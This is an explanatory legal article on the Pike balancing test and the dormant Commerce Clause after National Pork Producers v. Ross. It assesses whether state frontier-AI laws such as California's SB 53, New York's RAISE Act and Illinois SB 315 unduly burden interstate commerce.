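# The Pike balancing test and dormant Commerce Clause challenges to state frontier-AI laws

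## What is the Pike test, and when does a court use it?

US courts use the Pike test to decide whether a state law that treats local and out-of-state businesses alike still burdens trade between the states so heavily that the Constitution forbids it. The law stands unless that burden is "clearly excessive in relation to the putative local benefits". The U.S. Supreme Court set out this test in *Pike v. Bruce Church, Inc.* (1970), a dispute about where an Arizona grower could pack its cantaloupes.

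The Pike test is one part of the dormant Commerce Clause, the limit on state laws that courts infer from Congress's power over interstate commerce and that applies even when Congress has not legislated. It matters for artificial intelligence because states have legislated before Congress. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act place safety and disclosure duties on developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. These developers sell nationwide, so critics of the laws ask whether one state may set terms that end up affecting everyone else. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz argued in September 2025 that some of these laws burden interstate commerce too heavily. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI thinks the argument is unlikely to succeed (*Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, 2025).

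### From a power of Congress to a limit on the states

Article I of the Constitution lets Congress regulate commerce "among the several States", with other countries and with Native American tribes. The clause does not expressly prohibit the states from doing anything. *Dormant Commerce Clause*, an encyclopedia entry by Eule, points out that the text does not say what power the states keep where Congress has not acted, and that the delegates who drafted the Constitution in 1787 discussed free trade surprisingly little. Lawyers have nonetheless long accepted that the grant of power implies some restriction on the states even when Congress has not used it.

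The case for reading it that way is partly historical. In a letter from late in his life, quoted in the notes to Chan Robles' *Constitution of the USA*, James Madison described the commerce power as mainly "a negative and preventive provision against injustice among the States". Justice Benjamin Cardozo made the same point in *Baldwin v. G. A. F. Seelig* (1935), a case about New York's attempt to keep out cheap milk from other states, when he wrote that the peoples of the states "must sink or swim together". The U.S. Supreme Court repeated the line in a later milk case, *H.P. Hood & Sons v. Du Mond* (1949).

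*Eliminating State Law "Obstruction" of National Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a post in the Yale Journal on Regulation, makes a further, practical argument for having courts police state laws that harm neighbouring states. Congress's commerce power now reaches so far that states could hardly regulate local business if that power were exclusive, so they have to share it. But Congress has no routine for checking thousands of state statutes for such harm, and it is slow to act when it finds some.

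Some justices reject the dormant, or negative, Commerce Clause altogether. Clarence Thomas has written that it "has no basis in the text of the Constitution", a remark quoted in Farlow's *Hal 9000 "among the Several States"*, a law student's post on AI regulation. The Court has kept the doctrine but applies it cautiously. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), which upheld California's ban on pork from tightly confined pigs, the Court called for "extreme caution" before a judge uses an implied power to block a state law that voters or legislators chose.

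### Three strands

Most of the case law is about discrimination, which means treating out-of-state economic interests worse than in-state ones. A discriminatory law is almost always invalid. To save it, the state must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a legitimate local purpose and that no reasonable, non-discriminatory alternative exists, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Narrows Dormant Commerce Clause and Upholds State Animal Welfare Law* (2023). For example, a federal appeals court struck down Maine's requirement that every officer and director of a medical marijuana dispensary live in the state. A frontier-AI law that burdened outside developers and exempted local ones would be subject to the same standard, and Bullock expects it would fail.

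Extraterritoriality, the second and least settled strand, concerns state regulation of commerce that takes place wholly outside the state's borders. In *Healy v. Beer Institute* (1989), the Supreme Court struck down a Connecticut law that made out-of-state beer merchants affirm that their prices in Connecticut were no higher than in neighbouring states. Challengers later read *Healy* and similar cases as a near-automatic ban on any law that in practice controls business elsewhere, but the justices unanimously rejected that reading in *Ross*. A narrower limit survives, at least for prices. A memo by the law firm Arnold & Porter, *Restrictions under the Dormant Commerce Clause on State Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), describes a 2025 decision in which the federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit blocked Minnesota from regulating what drug makers charged wholesalers in sales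 outside Minnesota.

The Pike test governs the remaining kind of challenge, undue burden. A court applies it when a law treats in-state and out-of-state businesses alike and regulates something inside the state, but still hinders trade with other states.

The strands are not clearly separated. One group of cases concerns conflicting state rules that an interstate business cannot easily obey all at once. The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, groups these cases with extraterritoriality and notes that commentators doubt whether either ground adds much to the other two strands. The Yale Journal on Regulation post treats them as a separate, "more amorphous" line of cases about non-discriminatory laws. The classification matters for AI because opponents of state AI laws complain mainly about a patchwork of differing rules.

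### Preemption, and permission from Congress

Preemption is a different ground for striking down a state law. A valid federal statute or regulation displaces the state's rule because the Constitution's Supremacy Clause puts federal law first. A court deciding a preemption claim therefore has a federal text to interpret. In *Florida Avocado Growers v. Paul* (1963), the Supreme Court found that federal rules had not displaced a California standard for avocados. The two sets of rules differed but did not conflict, and the justices saw no sign that Congress meant to regulate the field exclusively. A dormant Commerce Clause case has no such federal text, and the court looks at what the state law does to commerce.

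Writers on AI policy often use "preempt" for both preemption by federal law and invalidation under the dormant Commerce Clause. Farlow, for example, warns that the Commerce Clause might "preempt" state AI laws without any action by Congress, which is a dormant Commerce Clause claim. President Trump's December 2025 executive order on state AI laws distinguished the two grounds and directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states on either one. Bullock notes that the order itself displaced no state law, because a president generally cannot do that alone.

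Because courts infer the dormant limit from Congress's silence, Congress can lift it by passing a law. It can authorise a state law that would otherwise fail, even a discriminatory one, if its intent is "unmistakably clear", as the Congressional Research Service explains in *State Marijuana Laws and the Dormant Commerce Clause* (2026). Courts read that phrase strictly. Since fiscal year 2015, Congress has barred the Justice Department from spending money to stop states from carrying out their medical marijuana laws. Maine's defenders argued that Congress had thereby consented to the state's residency rule, but the First Circuit reasoned that tolerating a state's marijuana market is not the same as approving favouritism within it. The Second Circuit took the same view of New York's licensing rules, holding that Congress "must approve the protection itself".

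In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Farlow reads the vote as congressional approval of those laws, but that would be a weak defence in court because Congress must authorise such laws in unmistakable terms. The vote produced no statute that permits states to regulate AI, and declining to forbid regulation falls far short of authorising it. State frontier-AI laws therefore remain open to challenge under the Pike test.

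### The cantaloupes of Parker, Arizona

Bruce Church, Inc. grew and packed fruit and vegetables in Arizona and California. In 1964 it leased about 6,400 acres of arid, uncultivated land at Parker, Arizona, and spent more than $3 million clearing, levelling and irrigating it. From 1966 the land produced cantaloupes of unusually high quality. Ripe cantaloupes spoil fast, so the company had to pick, pack and ship them at once. Because it had no packing shed at Parker, it took them in bulk to its efficient sheds 31 miles away in Blythe, California. The melons then went to market in containers that bore the name of the California packer.

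In 1968 the official who enforced the Arizona Fruit and Vegetable Standardization Act ordered the company to stop. The Act required cantaloupes grown in Arizona for sale to travel in closed standard containers of a type the official approved. The company could not pack that many melons without a shed, there was none nearby on the Arizona side, and a crop worth $700,000 was about to ripen. It sued in federal court and won an emergency order, then a permanent one. Both sides agreed on the facts. The most important was that compliance would force the company to build a packing plant in or near Parker, which would take many months and cost about $200,000.

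Arizona appealed and argued first that the order did not burden interstate commerce because it governed only the packing of melons inside Arizona, before shipment. The state relied on two older decisions upholding Mississippi taxes on cotton in local warehouses. Justice Potter Stewart, who wrote the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion, found two differences. The cotton had come to rest in Mississippi with no known destination outside it, while the melons were bound for Blythe from the moment of harvest. And Mississippi had taxed work already done there, whereas Arizona's order would pull in work that the company did elsewhere. Stewart added that, under Arizona's reasoning, any state could require goods to be processed there before export, and the Court had consistently struck down such laws.

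### The test in order

Having found a burden, the Court still had to decide whether it was an unconstitutional one. Stewart drew a general rule out of earlier cases that had put the matter in various ways. As a sequence of questions, it runs like this:

1. Does the law regulate even-handedly? If it favours local businesses, the much stricter rule on discrimination applies instead.
2. Does it pursue a legitimate local interest? Without one, the state has nothing to put on the scale.
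3. Are its effects on interstate commerce only incidental, a by-product of the regulation and not its object?
4. Is the burden on that commerce clearly excessive in relation to the putative local benefits?
5. Could the state promote its interest as well with a lesser impact on interstate activity? In the opinion this is part of the weighing and not a separate hurdle. A court will tolerate less burden if a milder law would do the same job.

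Two words in the fourth question, "putative" and "clearly", favour the state. "Putative" means supposed or reputed, so the natural reading is that the court weighs the benefits the law is meant to bring, and the state need not prove that they have arrived. That reading is open to dispute. *State Benefits Under the Pike Balancing Test of the Dormant Commerce Clause* (Fox, 2003), a long law review note, examines whether putative or actual benefits should count. The choice matters most for a law against a harm that has not yet happened. "Clearly" means that a judge who thinks the costs probably outweigh the benefits by a little must uphold the law.

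The challenger also bears the burden of proof. Under the discrimination rule, the state must justify its law, but a court strikes down a non-discriminatory law only "on a showing" that its burdens clearly outweigh its benefits, according to a 2008 Supreme Court decision that Arnold & Porter quote. Since *Ross*, a challenger will probably have to establish a substantial burden on interstate commerce before the court considers the law's benefits. Jordan (2025), in *What on Earth Is a Burden on Interstate Commerce?*, finds no obvious constitutional principle for deciding what qualifies as a burden, because states disagree about what is a cost, what is a benefit and how much each weighs. Arnold & Porter's lawyers think plaintiffs rarely won under the test even before 2023, though courts often let their cases continue long enough to gather evidence.

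Bruce Church won, although Arizona prevailed on the early questions. The Act applied to all cantaloupes grown in Arizona, regardless of who grew them. Its purpose was to stop growers from shipping poor or deceptively packed produce that would damage other growers' reputations, and the Court accepted that purpose as legitimate. Stewart was willing to call the effect on the company an "incidental consequence of a regulatory scheme".

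Arizona's case was weak at the balancing step because the Act's purpose did not fit Bruce Church. The state objected that the company left Arizona's name off good melons, not that it put the name on bad ones. It wanted buyers to know where the fruit came from so that other growers would share the credit. Stewart found it "not easy to see" why they should benefit at the company's expense. He assumed the interest was legitimate but called it "tenuous" and "minimal at best". There was also little risk of deception, since California had a virtually identical statute and required the same containers.

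The Court weighed that interest against the burden of a packing plant the company did not need. The $200,000 cost was not ruinous, at less than a third of what one season's crop would bring in, but Stewart wrote that the nature of the burden mattered more. The Court had long distrusted laws that make a business do in the home state what it could do more efficiently elsewhere, and had called this burden "virtually *per se* illegal" even where the state's aim was sound. He relied on *Toomer v. Witsell* (1948), in which South Carolina had required shrimp boats to unload and pack their catch in its own ports. Arizona replied that such laws were meant to keep jobs at home, while its own was not. That distinction hurt Arizona's case, because the reputation of other melon growers was a lesser interest than local employment, which could not itself justify such a requirement.

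The Court made no finding on milder alternatives. The obvious one is a labelling rule, which could have let buyers know where the melons grew without moving the packing to Arizona, though the state might have had trouble enforcing it on boxes filled in California. The Court left the rest of the Act alone. Arizona could still apply it to growers who packed in the state, and could forbid misleading use of its name on produce from elsewhere.

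Pike itself involved very little balancing, because the state's interest was weak and the Court already regarded the burden, a requirement to move work into the state, as nearly forbidden. A company that faces an expensive rule but can keep its work where it is has a harder case to make than Bruce Church did.

The state's interest might also be stronger. Stewart specified that the Court was not dealing with "legislation in the field of safety", where judges had long accepted local regulation, or with a law to protect Arizona's consumers from contaminated food. He added that a burden like this one could "perhaps be tolerated" if the state had a more compelling interest. Bullock relies on the safety remark in defending state AI laws. The remark helps that defense but decides little, because the Court was not reviewing a safety law. Stewart had also taken the words from a dissent in *Southern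 Pacific Co. v. Arizona* (1945), where the majority struck down a limit on train length that Arizona had defended as a safety measure.

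## What did National Pork Producers v. Ross change?

Bruce Church won because Arizona's order would have required it to move its packing into the state. The pork producers in *Ross*, by contrast, could raise and slaughter pigs wherever they liked, but could not sell the meat in California unless the breeding pigs had enough room. They lost, and later challengers can no longer win just by showing that a state law changes how companies do business elsewhere. Under the Pike test, lower courts now look for harm to the interstate market as a whole, which higher costs for some firms do not establish.

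### Proposition 12

About 63% of participating California voters approved Proposition 12 in November 2018. Among other things, it forbids the sale in California of whole pork from breeding pigs kept so tightly that they cannot lie down, stand up, stretch their limbs or turn around, or from their immediate offspring, wherever the pigs lived. Supporters objected to farms that keep pregnant sows in body-sized metal crates for 16 weeks, and said crowding also raised the risk of food poisoning. Opponents said existing methods were better for pigs and consumers.

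Two trade groups, the National Pork Producers Council and the American Farm Bureau Federation, sued. According to the Court's five opinions, reproduced on FindLaw, they alleged that compliance would raise production costs by 9.2% at the farm, or more than $13 a pig, and would require $290 million to $348 million of new capital. Most of these costs would fall first on other states, because California imports "almost all" the pork it eats. Justice Brett Kavanaugh put California's share of the consumer pork market at 13%, too much for many producers to give up. The producers acknowledged that 28% of the industry had already moved to some form of group housing, though even some of those farms would need changes.

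No court tested these figures at trial. A federal district court dismissed the complaint in 2020 for failing to state a valid legal claim, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, affirmed in 2021. The Supreme Court therefore had to decide only whether the facts alleged, if true, could amount to a violation. It ruled for California in May 2023.

### Effects outside the state

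The producers conceded that Proposition 12 treated California and out-of-state farmers alike, so they could not rely on the rule against discriminatory state laws. They first argued for a near-automatic ban on state laws that control commerce outside the state, but all nine justices rejected that argument.

Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for the U.S. Supreme Court, reexamined the three price cases the producers relied on. In *Baldwin*, New York had barred milk from other states unless the farmer received New York's minimum price. In *Brown-Forman* (1986), New York had required liquor distillers to affirm that they charged no less in other states, and *Healy* concerned a similar Connecticut rule for beer. Gorsuch concluded that each state had discriminated by trying to take away outsiders' price advantage. He also thought the producers' proposed ban would invalidate far too many laws. State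 income taxes prompt people to move and environmental rules influence where companies build factories, yet nobody considers such laws unconstitutional for that reason.

The Court overruled none of the three cases. It described their rule as covering statutes that fix prices or tie in-state prices to prices elsewhere. In a footnote, it also distinguished *Edgar v. MITE Corp.* (1982), which involved an Illinois takeover law that applied to share offers made wholly outside Illinois. A state that directly regulates deals in other states between people with no connection to it may still violate the Constitution. Proposition 12 did not do that, since it covered only pork that companies chose to sell in California.

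### The votes on Pike

The producers also argued that the law failed the *Pike* test. In Part IV-A of Gorsuch's opinion, five justices agreed on how to describe that test. Gorsuch wrote that most *Pike* cases either uncover hidden discrimination or protect interstate transport such as trucks and trains. He read *Pike* itself as a case about shielding Arizona's packers from competition. That reading is debatable because Justice Stewart had accepted in *Pike* the state's explanation that it wanted to protect its growers' reputation. Five justices still joined it, and it puts a challenger who cannot show discrimination "well outside *Pike*'s heartland", though Part IV-A did not rule such challenges out.

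The majority then broke up:

| Justices | Part IV-A: Pike mostly targets hidden discrimination | Part IV-B: judges cannot weigh these costs and benefits | Part IV-C: no substantial burden pleaded | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gorsuch, Thomas | Joined | Joined | Joined | Affirm |
| Barrett | Joined | Joined | Did not join | Affirm |
| Sotomayor, Kagan | Joined | Did not join | Joined | Affirm |
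| Roberts, Alito, Kavanaugh, Jackson | Did not join | Did not join | Did not join | Vacate and remand |
| **Votes in favour** | **5** | **3** | **4** | **5–4 to affirm** |

Part IV-D, a reply to Chief Justice John Roberts, had the same three votes as Part IV-B.

The *Pike* balancing test survived *Ross*. Justice Kavanaugh counted six justices who would keep it for laws like the one in *Ross*: Sotomayor, Kagan and the four partial dissenters. He left out Justice Barrett, but she did not reject the test in general. She wrote that a law whose burdens clearly exceed its local benefits "flunks *Pike* balancing", and objected only to balancing the particular interests in this case.

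Gorsuch, Thomas, Sotomayor and Kagan thought the producers had not pleaded a substantial burden. They relied on *Exxon Corp. v. Governor of Maryland* (1978), in which the Court upheld a ban on oil producers and refiners running petrol stations in Maryland. All the affected producers were from other states, but other interstate retailers could take over their business. The Court said in *Exxon* that the Commerce Clause protects the interstate market, not particular firms or their "methods of operation". Gorsuch reasoned that pork farmers could likewise give all their pigs more room, separate out the pigs meant for California, or stop selling there. Sales might then pass from one group of out-of-state farmers to another. In his view, the producers also could not count costs that Californian shoppers ended up paying for a law Californians had adopted.

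Roberts replied that the complaint alleged more than the cost of compliance. Processors cut up each hog and ship the parts to different states, so the producers alleged that California's rules would force changes even on farmers who did not want to sell there. Roberts pointed out that a majority in *Edgar* had counted a law's nationwide reach as a burden under Pike, even though only a plurality had found the law invalid for that reason alone. Barrett agreed that the alleged costs were "pervasive" and would fall mainly outside California. Five justices therefore thought the producers had pleaded a substantial burden.

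Gorsuch had two good objections to Roberts's approach. A seller of horsemeat or fireworks could use it to challenge any state's ban on the product, since every ban closes off part of the national market. And if the burden was large because California is a large market, voters in small states would have more freedom to regulate than voters in big ones. Roberts answered that he would count only broad effects on producers who did not want to sell in the regulating state, and that a challenger would still have to show that the burden was clearly excessive.

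The producers' costs were financial, while Californians had voted for the law partly for moral reasons. Gorsuch, borrowing a comparison from an earlier case, likened weighing the two to deciding "whether a particular line is longer than a particular rock is heavy". The producers urged the Court to discount the law's benefits, arguing that California had little interest in pigs elsewhere and had exaggerated the health gains. But they also conceded that a state may ban goods it considers immoral, such as those made with child labour, and may often act against "imperfectly understood" health risks. Those concessions made it hard to treat the benefits as negligible.

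Six justices were less troubled by comparing a law's burdens and benefits. Roberts and Sotomayor noted that courts weigh unlike things in other areas of law. Sotomayor added that a court can avoid the comparison by asking, as Pike does, whether another law would achieve the same goal with less burden on interstate commerce. Gorsuch's argument is strongest where the benefit is moral. Barrett said she would have let the claim proceed if the burdens and benefits had been ones a court can recognise and compare. She might therefore vote the other way in a case about accidents or financial losses.

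The Pike claim could survive only if five justices thought both that the producers had pleaded a substantial burden and that a court could weigh it. Five accepted the first point and six the second, but only Roberts, Alito, Kavanaugh and Jackson accepted both. Barrett thought a court could not weigh the burden, and Sotomayor and Kagan thought the producers had not pleaded a substantial one, so the claim failed.

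If Roberts's view had prevailed, the Court would have vacated the Ninth Circuit's judgment without striking down Proposition 12. The Ninth Circuit would then have decided whether the producers had plausibly alleged that the law's burden on interstate commerce outweighed its local benefits. If they had, the case would have moved past dismissal, but they would still have had to prove that claim.

The split left lower courts to work out which reasoning binds them. When no single rationale has five votes, courts usually follow the narrowest one that supports the result. Kavanaugh thought that was Part IV-C, which found that the complaint failed to allege a substantial burden on interstate commerce. Sotomayor also described her ground as much narrower than Gorsuch's. Gorsuch answered in a footnote that the judgment depended "equally" on Parts IV-B and IV-C. If Kavanaugh is right, a challenger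 with a better complaint could still win, as he noted himself. He also suggested that Proposition 12 might raise questions under other clauses of the Constitution.

### What lower courts have done with it

Federal appeals over a California AI law would go to the Ninth Circuit, so that court's recent reading of *Ross* matters most here. In *Flynt v. Bonta* (2025), three California residents challenged a licensing rule for cardrooms, where players bet against one another rather than the house. The rule bars anyone who owns more than 1% of a casino-style gambling business, in California or elsewhere, from holding a cardroom licence. The plaintiffs wanted to invest in casinos in states that allow them.

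Judge Daniel Bress rejected the discrimination and extraterritoriality claims. The rule applied to everyone alike, and it regulated cardrooms in California even though it limited what their owners could do elsewhere. On Pike, the panel did not consider the rule's benefits because it found no substantial burden. Only a small group of people had to give up investments, and their losses did not amount to a loss to the interstate market. Bress read the opinions in *Ross* as agreeing that a substantial burden is a threshold requirement, although no passage on the point had a majority. The Ninth Circuit had already required such a burden before *Ross*.

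Bress also reasoned that if hundreds of millions of dollars in costs were not enough for the pork producers' claim to succeed, the cardroom owners' claim had to fail. That reasoning is weakened by the view of five justices that those costs might well be a substantial burden. But the Ninth Circuit had itself found no such burden in the pork case, and the Supreme Court affirmed its judgment. The panel did leave room for challengers who cannot show discrimination to argue that states have inconsistent rules for an activity that is "inherently national" or needs uniform regulation. Gambling, which states have long regulated, did not qualify.

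In a filing to the Supreme Court, the Iowa Pork Producers Association (2024) argued that the Ninth Circuit should not have rejected the group's own challenge to Proposition 12, because six justices in Ross had kept Pike and five had recognised a burden. The Court declined to hear the case on 30 June 2025, though Kavanaugh noted that he would have taken it, according to SCOTUSblog.

The First Circuit upheld a similar Massachusetts pork law in *Triumph Foods, LLC v. Campbell* (2025). The trial judge had ruled that *Ross* defeated the Pike claim as a matter of law, without any need for evidence. The appeals court affirmed, agreeing that the law imposed no substantial burden, according to Justia's *Agriculture Law Opinion Summaries*. That makes *Ross* look more final than the opinions in *Ross* suggest, though the Massachusetts and California laws are very close. Triumph petitioned the U.S. Supreme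 Court for review in March 2026, according to the docket in *Triumph Foods, LLC v. Campbell* (2026). Massachusetts replied in its *Brief in Opposition* (2026) that *Ross* forecloses the Pike theory. Triumph has also sued over Proposition 12. *Prop 12 lawsuit survives key ruling* (Neeley, 2026) reported that a court had dismissed most of Triumph's claims but let the case continue.

Discrimination claims have done better. The Massachusetts trial judge struck out an exemption for pork sold on the premises of a federally inspected plant, because Triumph could have used it only by opening a plant in the state. Law360's *Justices Won't Review Ohio's Out-Of-State Wine Sales Law* reported that the Supreme Court left in place a ruling against Ohio's ban on wine shipments from out-of-state retailers.

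Gorsuch told the producers to take their complaint to Congress, and the industry has kept trying to get a law passed there. *The Meat Industry's Tireless Effort to Keep Live Pigs in Coffins* (Groz, 2026) describes the Save Our Bacon Act, a bill that would override state and local standards for meat and dairy across the country.

### Is extraterritoriality dead?

Minnesota lost a case on this ground two years after *Ross*. Its law barred manufacturers from imposing an "excessive price increase" on any generic or off-patent drug that reached a consumer in the state. The thresholds for an excessive increase included a rise of more than $30 for a 30-day supply. But manufacturers usually sell to national wholesalers, and neither the manufacturers who sued nor the three largest wholesalers were Minnesota companies. The state conceded that the law let it penalise a Colorado manufacturer for the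 price it charged a New Jersey distributor if the drugs later reached Minnesota.

In *Ass'n for Accessible Medicines v. Keith Ellison, Atty. General* (2025), the Eighth Circuit held that the challenged Minnesota law controlled prices outside the state and was probably unconstitutional. The court did not require a finding of discrimination because it read *Baldwin* and *Healy* as setting a separate rule that survived *Ross*. In *Association for Accessible Medicines v. Ellison* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota entered a final judgment permanently barring enforcement, but only against sales outside Minnesota.

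The Ninth Circuit reads the same passages differently. In *Flynt*, Bress wrote that the old price cases depended on a discriminatory purpose, not on any separate rule about territory. Gorsuch's opinion supports both readings, because he explains the cases as ones about discrimination but restates their rule as one about prices. The results are easier to reconcile, since California set conditions on a local licence, while Minnesota penalised the price of a sale in another state.

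Other courts have disagreed about very similar drug laws. The Congressional Research Service's *State Actions to Lower Drug Prices* contrasts a 2018 appeals court decision against Maryland's law with a 2025 district court decision that refused to block Illinois's. The Illinois case went to the Seventh Circuit, where the parties were still filing briefs in July 2026, according to Georgetown Law's *Association for Accessible Medicines v. Raoul*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce argues in a brief supporting the manufacturers that a state may not directly regulate out-of-state deals between parties with no connection to it, according to the Chamber's *Association for Accessible Medicines v. Raoul* (2026).

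Scholars are divided too. Brannon Denning (2023) declared extraterritoriality dead in the subtitle of an article for the Cato Supreme Court Review. Legal Planet's *Taming the Dormant Commerce Clause* (2023) found that no justice, except possibly Kavanaugh, favoured a special rule. Badger (2025), in *The Gadfly of the Dormant Commerce Clause*, writes instead that the doctrine persists. Kalen (2026), in *Pork Producers, Product Bans, and Petering Out Dormant Commerce Clause Extraterritoriality Inquiries*, would abandon both extraterritoriality and Pike balancing and ask only whether a state discriminated on purpose.

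Ross rejected the broad version of the extraterritoriality doctrine, under which effects in other states were almost enough to invalidate a law. The narrow version at issue in the Minnesota case remains in dispute, as does whether it belongs to the dormant Commerce Clause at all. Gorsuch noted that courts have also used the Due Process Clause and the Full Faith and Credit Clause to decide how far a state's power reaches.

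The Ninth Circuit has not decided whether two of its older rulings are still good law after *Ross*. One barred California from requiring royalties on art sold elsewhere merely because the seller lived in California. The other barred the state from dictating how companies disposed of medical waste after it left California. In *Flynt*, the state argued that *Ross* had undermined both rulings, but the panel distinguished them and left the question open.

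The Supreme Court may touch on these limits in *Suncor Energy v. Boulder County*, a climate-damage suit it agreed in February 2026 to hear. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Cert Grant in Climate Case* notes that the briefs raise many questions about a state's power over conduct outside the state. But according to Jones Day's *U.S. Supreme Court to Hear Climate Change Preemption Case* (2026), the main question the Court took is whether federal law precludes such suits. The justices could answer that without mentioning the dormant Commerce Clause.

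## Do frontier-AI laws place a heavy burden on interstate commerce?

The frontier-AI laws that states have enacted so far probably do not burden interstate commerce heavily, at least for companies that keep control of their models. California, New York and Illinois mainly require large developers to publish safety plans, report serious incidents and file paperwork, and a developer can do much of that once for the whole country. SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have been easier to challenge because it set conditions on training and releasing models. The best argument against the newer laws concerns open-weight models, which anyone can download and run in any state.

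### What the four measures require

All four measures cover models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. SB 1047 also used training cost as a criterion. The three later laws use revenue instead, and place their main duties on a "large frontier developer", defined as one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The details below come from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

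| | SB 1047 (California) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act as amended (New York) | SB 315 (Illinois) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in training compute; some costly fine-tuned models | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations, if developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | Over 10^26 operations |
| Revenue threshold | None | Over $500 million for the main duties | Over $500 million for the main duties | Over $500 million for the main duties |
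| Trigger | Start of training; use or release | Training a covered model; release | Training a covered model; release; activity in New York (for filing) | Training a covered model; release; activity in Illinois (for filing) |
| Main duties | Before training: security, shutdown capability, safety protocol. Later: no release at unreasonable risk, annual audit, incident reports within 72 hours | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish a report with each new model; report incidents within 15 days | SB 53's publication duties; incident reports within 72 hours; file ownership and contact details; share the state's costs | New York's duties, plus an annual independent audit and whistleblower protections |
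| Main civil penalties | Up to 10% of training compute cost, then 30%, for violations that cause harm or imminent danger | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then $3 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
| Status | Vetoed 29 September 2024 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Signed 6 July 2026; filing from January 2027, framework and audits from January 2028 |

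Smaller developers of covered models must still publish basic facts about each release, such as its date and intended uses, and report critical incidents. But the million-dollar penalties in the three enacted laws apply only to large developers.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's frontier-AI law in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had already agreed on changes with legislators, and signed them in March 2026. The changes replaced much of the law's text with California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Illinois then went further than both states by becoming the first to require outside audits, according to *Illinois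 Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

### Why SB 1047 was more exposed

Under SB 1047, a developer would have needed cybersecurity protections, a way to shut the model down and a written safety protocol before it began training. The bill did not limit these duties to training in California, so on a literal reading they would have applied to a training run in Texas. It also barred a developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. California's attorney general could have asked a court for an injunction. Developers usually release one model for the whole country, so an injunction could have kept a model from customers nationwide.

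The bill would also have applied to companies that ran large computing clusters. They would have had to identify any customer who used enough computing power to train a covered model, and be able to shut down that customer's work. Penalties would have risen with the size of the model. For a training run that used $100 million of computing power, a serious first violation could have cost $10 million and a later one $30 million.

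SB 53 leaves most of these decisions to the developer. A large developer must publish a framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk, and must follow it. The developer may change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. SB 53 does not stop a company from releasing a model that the state considers too dangerous. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called the bill "much narrower than its predecessor".

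That difference matters after *Ross* because a challenger to SB 1047 could have tried to show harm to the interstate market by alleging that California was delaying products for people in other states or withholding them. By contrast, publishing a safety framework does not by itself change the product anyone receives.

SB 1047 might still have survived a Pike challenge. It treated in-state and out-of-state developers alike, and many of its duties required only "reasonable care". Its author, Senator Scott Wiener, said it would codify commitments that large AI companies had already made, according to ASIS International's *California’s Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*. If so, the bill would have added less burden than its list of duties suggests. California can make the same argument for SB 53, because the legislature found that major developers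 were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily.

### Reaching into other states

Perault and Ramaswamy (2025), writing for Andreessen Horowitz, set out the challengers' case in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*. They wrote in September 2025, before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, and some of their objections concern provisions that New York later removed.

Perault and Ramaswamy argue that these laws regulate work done in other states. A company in Seattle or Austin would have to publish information about safety practices that its staff designed and carried out there. The original RAISE Act also set a threshold based on training cost, wherever the training took place, so a company could stay below it only by changing what it did in its own state. New York limited the Act to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state, but a developer with no New York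 customers could still fall under it if another company used its model in a New York service. The amended Act dropped the training-cost threshold but kept that geographic clause.

After *Ross*, a challenger needs to show that a state is directly regulating what happens elsewhere, not just affecting it. The California law in *Ross* regulated pork sales. In a16z's *The Dormant Commerce Clause, Explained*, appellate lawyer Paul Mezzina contrasts it with a law that bans raising pigs inhumanely anywhere if the pork later reaches California. Such a law would regulate farms in Iowa, and Mezzina thinks it would still raise serious constitutional questions.

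SB 53 is vulnerable to this objection because it applies to anyone who has trained a frontier model, even if neither the developer nor its users are in California. Illinois limits its filing rule, but not its framework rule, to models in the state. Judges could avoid the problem by reading the laws narrowly. Allon Kedem, another of the lawyers a16z interviewed, noted that courts sometimes read a broadly worded statute as covering only products used or sold in the state.

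California also has a better claim to regulate these companies than it had to regulate Iowa's pig farms, because many large AI developers have their headquarters in the state. When it requires a San Francisco company to document its safety practices, it is regulating a local business. Some of the cost also falls on California firms, which was hardly true of the pork law. This argument is weaker for New York and Illinois.

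The third lawyer, William Jay, worried about laws that forbid a company to market a model anywhere until it has filed disclosures with one state. He accepted that the paperwork might not be much of a burden, but objected to companies needing that state's permission to do business nationally. The New York and Illinois filing rules are narrower, because they bar a large developer only from developing, deploying or operating a model in the state, "in whole or in part", without a current filing. A company could therefore release the model elsewhere first, unless a court treats a national release as partly a release in New York or Illinois.

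Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas School of Law, argues more broadly in The Regulatory Review's *Extraterritorial Limits on States as Laboratories of AI Policy* that no state may project its laws into another, even when Congress has failed to deal with a serious danger. He quotes the RAISE Act's sponsor as saying the law would protect everyone in the "city, state, country, and world". Newsom likewise spoke of shaping AI policies "beyond our borders" when he signed SB 53, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. Such remarks might help a challenger show what legislators intended, but a court would still have to look at what the statutes require.

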